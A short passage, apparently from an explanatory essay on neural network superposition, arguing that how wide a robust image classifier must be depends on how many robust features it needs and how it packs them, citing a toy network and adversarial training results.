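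The second remedy, dropping features, can support the case for moderate capacity. If 750 of the features are non-robust and the ideal classifier doesn't need them, the existing 250 dimensions are enough for the rest. The toy network dropped 70 of its 100 features in this way, although the remaining 30 still had to share 20 dimensions.

Extra width helps only if the network doesn't fill it with new features. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that larger models represent more features because general tasks have a long tail of useful ones. This could help explain why large networks with standard training are still fragile. Adversarial training can discourage fragile features, but wide networks still gained features when Bereska and colleagues trained them this way. The width a robust classifier needs therefore depends on how many robust features it needs and how safely it can arrange them, and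 neither is known for photographs.
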